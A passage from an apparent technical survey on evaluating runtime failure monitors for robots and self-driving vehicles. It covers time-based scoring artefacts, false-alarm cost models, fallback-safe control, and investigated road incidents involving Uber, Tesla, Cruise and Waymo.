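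balanced accuracy = ½(1 − F_F(τ) + F_S(τ)) = ½(1 + [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)])

The best step is the one where the gap between the two shares is widest. If D⁺ is that widest gap, the ceiling is

½(1 + D⁺)

Suppose 90% of successful episodes have ended by step 30, but no failed ones have. An alarm that goes off at step 30 in every episode still running then has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, regardless of what the robot is doing.

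A tester can work out this ceiling from the lengths of the runs before choosing a monitor. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs. In the other four, most successful runs also continued to the time limit. When the ceiling is high, a monitor with high balanced accuracy may rely on something other than time, but its score is weak evidence that it does.

Li and colleagues also tested the explanation directly, with 816 new simulated runs of a single robot model. When every run lasted the same number of steps, the clock scored 0.500. When they ended the successful runs at the moment of success and changed nothing else, it scored 0.965.

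Römer and colleagues had already found that monitors which add up scores from the start of a run detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. So their method, FIPER, adds up scores only over a recent window, and they proposed a metric that rewards early alarms.

### Giving credit for early alarms

Time-weighted accuracy is balanced accuracy with each detected failure weighted by how early the alarm comes. The weight is 1 for an alarm at the start, 0.5 for one halfway to the time limit, and 0 for one at the last step. A monitor that catches every failure at the halfway point and raises no false alarms scores 0.75. If it caught them all at the last step instead, it would score 0.5, the same as a monitor that never raises an alarm.

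The clock no longer has an advantage on this metric. The last column of the table gives FIPER's balanced accuracy among runs still going at a quarter of the time limit.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock | FIPER at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
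| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | too few runs |

The clock never significantly beats FIPER on time-weighted accuracy, and it is clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. Li and colleagues count this in FIPER's favour, and they had named it in advance as a possible result. However, timing alone can still produce a respectable time-weighted score. The clock in the table gets its threshold from successful runs, and on Stacking that threshold was so late that the clock never fired. An alarm at the best possible fixed step would score 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both, although nobody could choose that step without knowing how the test runs ended.

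The comparison in the last column removes the clock's advantage entirely by including only runs that are still going at a fixed step. It checks which of them the monitor has flagged by then. These runs have all lasted equally long, so a clock can't separate them and scores exactly 0.5. FIPER does better than chance on Sorting and Stacking but not on PushT, whether at a quarter of the time limit or at the two later points that Li and colleagues checked. Pretzel has only 20 test runs, too few for a firm answer.

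An early fixed step leaves little time for a failure to become visible, while a late one leaves few successful runs to compare. The monitors can also rank differently at a fixed step than on the full test. On Sorting, 14 of the 15 pairs among five detectors and the clock reversed order between the full test and the quarter-way comparison, although the evidence for a reversal among the five detectors alone is weak.

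### When a clock is good enough

A timeout can be a good alarm. If nearly all successful runs finish within 30 steps, a run that reaches step 40 is worth checking. Agia distinguishes stalled progress from erratic failures, such as a robot arm that lurches between conflicting plans and may hit something. Erratic failures need a fast alarm, while a stalled robot can usually wait. A timeout is a very simple way to catch a stalled robot, but it is too slow for erratic failures because it can't fire until most successful runs would have finished.

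The clock did well on Agia's recordings of a real robot pushing a chair into place. Successful runs ended between steps 12 and 24, while failures lasted at least 40 steps. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the clock fired at step 24, catching all ten failures but also flagging two of the ten successes. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that judged the robot's progress from video, caught nine failures and raised no false alarms, but its correct alarms came at step 38 on average. It could check the video only twice per run. Twenty runs are too few to establish which method is better.

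Evaluations of a monitor with cameras should therefore measure how much it improves on using only elapsed time and the robot's own record of its movements. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,248 simulated runs of equal length, using monitors they had fixed beforehand. Adding images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set as a useful gain. The robot chooses its movements partly from what its cameras see, so the record of those movements may already contain much of the visual evidence. The test covered only two tasks.

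### What the step count leaves out

Time-weighted accuracy measures how soon an alarm comes after the start of the run, not after things begin to go wrong. If a robot drops a cup at step 80, an alarm at step 5 earns almost full credit even if it was a lucky guess made before anything unusual had happened, whereas an alarm at step 78 earns little, although it might be the only one based on evidence. To measure detection delay properly, someone has to mark when each failure began. This was easy in the lunar lander tests because the researchers injected the faults. Li and colleagues had no such marks for the robot runs, and they say that useful warning at the onset of failure remains unproven.

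Measuring delay in steps also leaves out computing time. The monitor must finish processing an image before it can sound an alarm, and the scene changes in the meantime. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used video to predict where a person's wrist would be half a second later. Their program took a median of 103 milliseconds per prediction and missed its 100-millisecond deadline every time. Replaying stored scores would not have shown this delay.

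## What a false alarm costs when it triggers an action

The seventh premise is that acting on the alarms is better than ignoring them. A monitor that gives early and fairly accurate warnings can still leave a system worse off than no monitor if its false alarms do more harm than its correct alarms prevent.

### When an alarm is worth raising

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) compares the expected cost of sounding an alarm with that of staying silent. Let p be the probability of a failure if the machine carries on. Silence costs p times the cost of a miss on average, and an alarm costs 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

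p/(1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of failure. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm once the odds exceed 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to computer-security alerts, using a probability threshold equal to the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

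An OOD score is not a probability of failure, so the designer also needs to know how common failures are. Suppose one frame in 10,000 leads to a failure, and detector A, the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.99, scores those frames above the others. The rule then gives these operating points:

| A miss is as bad as | Best false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 0.009% | 32% |
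| 100 false alarms | 0.1% | 60% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1% | 83% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 5% | 95% |

The usual 5% false-alarm rate is the right choice here only if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. That might be true for a car that slows slightly at a false alarm but could hit someone after a miss. It is probably not true for a warehouse robot that calls a technician at each alarm.

The rule also assumes that the fallback costs nothing and prevents all of the harm when an alarm is correct. In a control loop, the cost of a miss should be the loss that the fallback would prevent, minus the cost of the fallback. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm but the fallback prevents only half of the harm, the odds have to exceed 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 10, even before subtracting the fallback's cost.

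### What the machine and its operators pay

Lost time is the simplest consequence of a false alarm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates this loss from the monitor's benefit with three measures: safety gain (the hazard a monitor removes), residual hazard (what remains) and availability cost (the useful operation lost). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They define safety gain as the share of the network's wrong answers that the monitor rejects, and availability cost as the share of right answers it rejects.

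These shares aren't enough to determine whether a monitor is worth having. If a network errs on 10% of images, a monitor that rejects half of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones removes 50 errors per 1,000 images and loses 180 good answers. It is worth using only if an error does more harm than losing 3.6 good answers. Adding monitors can also reduce availability further, because their false alarms add up. Dario and colleagues, for example, check the aircraft's position first, then four properties of the image such as brightness, and finally the network's internal features.

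The delay caused by a false alarm can be dangerous. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) covers a drone that has to choose a landing zone from camera images. A false alarm makes the drone reject a safe zone and prolong its search. The manoeuvre that follows an alarm may also be riskier than normal operation, for example when a drone lands without knowing what is below it.

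In their review of OOD detection for safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to stop believing it. They also criticise papers that treat "in-distribution" as a synonym for "safe". In one of their examples, a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under a black one, since ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. But a detector that reacts to every unfamiliar feature may keep stopping the robot. They recommend specifying a detector's requirements as a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, and deriving both rates from the requirements of the whole system.

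Designers often set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how most of the resulting alarms are false and operators respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms reduced drivers' compliance, and others in which compliance stayed about the same at different false-alarm rates. In one of its own experiments, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings. Designers therefore can't assume that each false alarm reduces trust by a fixed amount.

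People may also switch the monitor off. A system at the US Federal Aviation Administration's Guam radar warned controllers when an aircraft was too low. It originally covered everything within 54 nautical miles. According to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), someone restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 miles out to get rid of many nuisance alerts. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

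Investigators mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach, but the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, also lists the restricted warning system as a contributing cause. A working system would have given about 64 seconds' warning, according to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022). The system was an altitude alarm, not an OOD detector, but it had the same weakness, in that its false alarms led to its detection rate near the airport falling to zero. A test of the original software would not have predicted that drop.

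### Replaying a robot's run from the same moment

A log of a robot's run records what happened after an alarm, but not what would have happened without it. A simulator can produce both outcomes. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues saved the complete state of a simulated robot at regular intervals, restored each state several times and tried different actions from it.

The experiments used two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robots attempted household-style handling tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-Spatial and its harder variant, LIBERO-Plus. Of the 1,562 original runs, 262 failed, all by reaching the limit of 220 steps. The simulator then ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states.

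At the start of each branch, the robot either continued or followed a fixed recovery script, in which it froze, put down anything it appeared to be holding, drew back its arm and then resumed the task. The script took 20 or 30 steps, and the robot still had to finish within the original 220. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not simulate a third action, stopping and resetting, but calculated its cost from the run logs.

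Small random disturbances to the arm made the branches differ. Most states got four branches for each action, and states near the decision boundary got 16. The researchers used a cautious estimate of the success rate, so that a few lucky branches would not count as proof. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states with the original settings, and the robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time.

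### The last moment at which an action can help

The recoverability horizon is the last saved state from which an available action has at least a given chance of success, here 50%. It depends on both the action and the robot's situation. The table shows how many failed runs had such a state.

| Robot and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
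| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with added noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with more noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if the robot could use either action. For the other 32, the robot would have had less than a 50% chance of finishing that attempt even with a perfectly timed alarm. A better recovery procedure might have saved some of them, since the study tried only one script.

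The script didn't help π0.5 overall and did harm in the two noisy settings. This may be because failures caused by random noise often need only another try, while the script uses up time and makes the robot let go of objects. The "continue" figures also depend on the small disturbances added to each branch. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues removed these disturbances, continuing never succeeded in the 61 replayable failures of the first robot, because the robot repeated the same mistakes. The script still produced recoverable states in 31 of those failures.

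The horizon often came early, at a median of step 44 for the first robot when continuing and step 64 with the script. Where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon for continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so anyone who waited for a visible mistake would have intervened too late. In each setting, every real monitor raised most of its alarms after the horizon for continuing. But an alarm at a random time would also have come after that horizon in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so a late alarm is weak evidence that the monitor is poor.

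### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping and resetting is always possible, whether or not the attempt is recoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work out the false-alarm rate f* at which this response costs exactly as much as never intervening:

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · c · (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

Δ = 1 + c · (t_fa − T_s)

The unit of cost is one reset. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks.

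| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail without a monitor | 0.137 |
| d | Share of failures the monitor catches | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 |
| t_d | Average step of a correct alarm | 133 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| T_s | Average natural length of the successful runs it interrupts | 116 |
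| C_never | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.297 |

The value of c rests on an assumption that a typical successful run, 97 steps long, costs a tenth of a reset.

A failed run ends in a reset with or without an alarm, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining steps. That is 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt, or 1.297, less 0.056 for the 54 steps that the interrupted run no longer needs. The total is 1.241 resets, so one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. There are also 0.159 failures for every success, of which the monitor catches 87.9%. Multiplying these together gives

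f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 0.010

False alarms are acceptable on at most 1% of successful runs. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 99 clean runs.

An ideal detector would catch every failure at step 0 (d = 1, t_d = 0). It would save all 220 steps, equivalent to 0.227 resets, and would break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.8% to 3.3%, depending on which successful runs it interrupted and when. For π0.5 the range is 2.0% to 2.4%. A detector with a false-alarm rate above these ranges loses more than it saves under these assumptions, however many failures it catches.

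Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the real monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms on validation runs, but it interrupted 7.25% of successful test runs. Each completed task required 0.0835 more resets than without the monitor, an increase of 28%. Even if the false alarm rate had been exactly 5%, with the same alarm times and detection rate, the monitor would still have added about 0.05 resets per completed task.

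None of the other monitors clearly beat never intervening on the two main sets of runs. One that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal features ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate on new tasks was 26.5% instead of the intended 5%, and it added 0.50 resets per completed task. A monitor for π0.5 that compared several proposed actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but still added an estimated 0.02 resets per completed task. A timer that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 performed practically the same as never intervening.

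Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on five of the usual measures of detection and timing, but on cost they never did better than doing nothing. Every failure lasted until the time limit, so even the length of the run predicted failure with a perfect AUROC, which is the clock artefact again.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds by cost for eight combinations of monitor and response. In five of them, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation runs produced no alarms on the test runs. Changing the response helped more than choosing thresholds this way. Sending the same alarms to the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, although no combination on the two main sets was clearly better than leaving the robot alone.

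### When failures also break things

The result depends heavily on what the cost model includes. It counts time and resets, which suits a simulated robot whose failures all consist of running out of time. A real robot might crush the object or hit a person. If stopping a failing run also prevents damage worth D resets, D joins the savings in the numerator. The average cost of a task without a monitor goes up too, because failures have become more expensive. With the other values unchanged, the break-even rate rises quickly:

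| Damage prevented per caught failure | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Half a reset | 6.2% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% |
| 10 resets | 50% |

At its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor would break even if each correct alarm prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, or the time of six successful runs. That is little damage for a robot that handles glassware. But the correct alarms came at step 133 on average, and an alarm can't prevent the damage if the glass has already broken. An unnecessary stop can also do damage, which would lower f* again.

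A smaller penalty for resets doesn't change the conclusion as much. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed a penalty equal to two successful runs instead of ten, the monitor still added 0.055 resets per task.

The failure rate matters more. For a robot that fails in 1% of runs instead of 14%, even the ideal detector would reduce costs only if its false alarm rate stayed below about 0.2%, if damage doesn't count. Improving the robot therefore makes a given monitor harder to justify. On a robot deliberately weakened so that it failed in 34% of runs, one monitor did reduce costs slightly. A company would have to measure its own failure rate and costs, since the study assumed its prices and used no physical robots.

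### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

Resetting a simulated arm is always safe, but a drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't safely land there. It may not be able to fly on either, because it needs the camera to avoid obstacles. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) address this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by changing how the machine behaves before any alarm.

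Sinha and colleagues build on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They add a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely using only the sensors that still work. For the drone, that could mean staying still on the ground away from the road. In a different task, it could mean climbing above a certain height.

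At every step the controller makes two plans. The nominal plan uses the camera to move toward the goal. The fallback plan uses only the reliable sensors and reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It has to work in any wind up to a stated strength and from every position the machine might be in, given a stated limit on the camera's error.

Both plans must begin with the same action. After the machine takes that action, it can still follow the rest of the fallback plan from where it is if the alarm sounds at the next step. If no alarm sounds, the controller makes two new plans. Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine never breaks its safety limits if a fallback plan exists at the start and the alarm sounds no later than the first camera error beyond the stated limit.

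They tested the controller on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In a landing task, an ordinary controller that relied on the camera crashed when vision failed, while theirs broke off the landing and flew away. In another task, the drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground. With their controller, it kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a path from which it could reach the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault, the drone came down on the unsafe strip.

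The machine loses time by slowing down even when no alarm sounds. Setting the limit on camera error involves a similar choice, because a higher limit makes the machine move more cautiously all the time and a lower one triggers the fallback more often.

### Setting the alarm from recorded faults

The proof requires a monitor that rarely misses an error beyond the limit. A threshold set on clean runs limits only false alarms, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate the threshold on perception faults instead. They record runs in the new setting while a supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback as soon as the error passes the limit. From each run with a fault, they keep only the OOD score at the moment the fallback is triggered.

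The monitor then raises the alarm unless a new score is lower than nearly all of these fault scores. With n recorded faults and a chosen allowance δ, the probability of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

With 39 faults and a total limit of 10%, δ is 0.075 and the threshold is the third-lowest fault score. A limit of 10% requires at least 10 faults, and a limit of 1% requires at least 100. With fewer faults, the monitor has to sound the alarm all the time.

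The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, but a useless score would cause constant false alarms.

### The taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on an aircraft taxiing down a runway in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. All 40,000 of the network's training images showed clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds and the system had no fallback, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 demonstration runs.

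The fallback was to brake to a stop, and the safety limit was to stay within six metres of the centre line. A heading error of more than 7 degrees or a position error of more than 1.3 metres counted as a perception fault. The OOD score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. About a third of the runs included darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow, at strengths from barely visible to almost blinding.

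The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. Its miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms, counted as stops in runs that never had a perception fault, were close to zero for miss limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway. The other stops interrupted runs that would have ended well. Someone who pays for delays would call these false alarms, but most of them aren't counted in the near-zero false-alarm rate, probably because the camera error did pass the limit, even though it did no harm.

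The calibration also needed far fewer examples than the training (100 runs against 40,000 images), though runs and images aren't directly comparable. Only about a third of the runs had bad weather, and some of that weather was too mild to cause a fault. With at most 33 faults, the method could not have guaranteed a miss rate below about 3%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The engineers must already have examples of failure from the new setting. This is realistic at an airport where they can make trial runs in the rain, but impossible for a first encounter with something nobody expected. The promised miss rate also holds only if later runs come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs and use the same controller. If the faults change, the limit on the miss rate loosens by an amount the engineers usually can't calculate.

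The remaining sensors have to stay accurate, the model of the machine has to be right, and the recovery set has to be safe in practice as well as in the equations. In the taxiing test, "safe" meant staying on the runway. A stopped aircraft met that condition, but at a busy airport another aircraft might be about to land behind it, so a braking system also has to check whether braking is safe at that moment.

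A system can instead choose its fallback during operation. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to propose fallbacks for the current situation and rejects those too close to known kinds of failure. This could cover situations for which nobody has defined a recovery set, but the safety of the fallback then depends partly on another learned model.

Sinha and colleagues' method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. An aircraft that brakes for a brief shower stays where it is, even if the camera works again a minute later. A false alarm in this system is much less likely to cause an accident than an unplanned stop is, but it can still end the trip.

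## Road vehicles: suppressed alarms and unnecessary stops

Self-driving and driver-assistance systems have made both kinds of error on public roads, and official investigations describe some of these errors in detail. The systems in the four cases below were hazard detectors, which look for obstacles and collisions, and rules that trigger a fallback, not OOD detectors of the kind that benchmarks test. The designers of these systems still had to choose how much evidence should trigger a response and what the response should be.

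### A one-second wait before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's self-driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

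| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
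| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; audible alert and gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early and kept detecting her, but the software never predicted her path correctly. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The design also made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

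At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that it could prevent only by braking harder than its design allowed. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which the system held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The delay works like a persistence rule, and here it used up five-sixths of the remaining time.

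After that second, the system could brake hard only if braking would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

If the car had braked fully when the one-second suppression began, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 43 mph, assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to reach full force. It had about 22 metres left at that point. The police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres, not counting the lag.

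Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's set-up switched it off in self-driving mode, partly because its commands to the brakes could conflict with those of Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

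Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. Unnecessary hard braking makes rear-end crashes more likely, though the figures don't show how many of these followed a false alarm.

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the system missed. She had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and the system didn't alert her when the suppression began. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

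A benchmark that scores detections would have counted the obstacle as detected 5.6 seconds before impact, without showing that only 0.2 seconds remained once the system was free to respond. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. But Uber made the changes after studying this crash, so the result resembles a detector's score on the outliers used to tune it.

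### Braking on an empty road

Drivers of some Tesla cars reported the opposite error, which they called phantom braking. With adaptive cruise control on, the car slowed sharply although the lane ahead was empty. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry on 16 February 2022. NHTSA's opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 cars.

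NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from the manufacturer, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. In the typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions.

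The timing suggests that Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone played a part, and some of Tesla's data are consistent with this. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But complaints had risen and fallen with publicity, so they are an unreliable measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily.

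The total is about 37 reports per 1,000 cars. Converting this into a false-alarm rate requires knowing how far the cars drove and how many events went unreported. If each car had covered 10,000 miles with the system on, there would have been about one report every 270,000 miles. If drivers had also reported only one event in 100, the cars would have braked unnecessarily about once every 2,700 miles.

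NHTSA cited the low hazard to drivers as a reason for closing the inquiry, since the cars stayed in their lanes and didn't fall back far enough to be hit by the vehicle behind. A car that slows by 15 mph over two seconds ends up about 7 metres closer to a follower travelling at constant speed. At 65 mph, a follower one second behind starts 29 metres back. But the gap keeps closing after the braking ends, and the two cars would touch about three seconds later if neither driver reacted. NHTSA wrote in the closing document that ending the inquiry is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

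A false alarm does less harm when someone is in the driving seat, because the driver feels the car slow and can override it at once. A miss is harder to catch, as it was for the Tempe operator, because the driver feels nothing until the crash. A robotaxi has nobody on board to correct either error. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, recalled its software in 2024 over unexpected braking, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* names rear-end collisions as the risk. One problem it lists is that the sensors became less precise when another road user followed closely. Some of the false alarms would therefore have come when they were most likely to cause a collision. A dataset benchmark counts every false alarm equally, whether or not another vehicle is close behind.

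Tesla's systems have also faced an inquiry into missed alarms. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars with the company's Full Self-Driving software. The alleged fault is in the component that should detect when poor visibility has degraded the system and warn the driver. Of the components in these cases, it is the most similar to an OOD detector.

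### A correct alarm and a harmful response

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis in which the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the second movement to the fallback action the car selected.

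The software correctly detected a collision and estimated its location from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar (laser) sensors, which detected only a raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact. This triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map kept the software from treating the spot as a stopping place.

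Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the published timelines and found that the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move at all after probably hitting a pedestrian. The dragging ended only because a wheel slipped against the woman's legs and the car registered a fault in its own motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

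The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, which isn't necessarily the least risky option. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. After an impact that the car can't locate reliably, staying still would mainly have delayed the drivers behind. The designers needed a fallback that would be tolerable even if the software had misjudged the collision.

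Koopman and Exponent emphasise different things about the first impact. Koopman cites Exponent's figures to argue that the car could have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent writes in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. They agree about the second movement, and Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

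Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, if such collisions are independent, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one per 10 million miles.

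A collision-detection benchmark would have counted this case as a success because the alarm was correct and immediate. It would not have measured how often the system picks the wrong response after a correct alarm.

### A power cut that stopped many cars at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

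The cars did well at individual junctions. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But their requests for confirmation arrived at the same time and formed a backlog. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities regulator that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., some five hours after the first signals failed. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the day, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to move it after the rest.

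Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help, so the stops can't simply be counted as false alarms. The disruption from the long stops is clearer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41. The agency cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

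The emergency hotline became a second bottleneck. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending the service didn't immediately clear the streets. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A single car could have passed a test at a dark signal without revealing such a failure.

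### When many alarms share one cause

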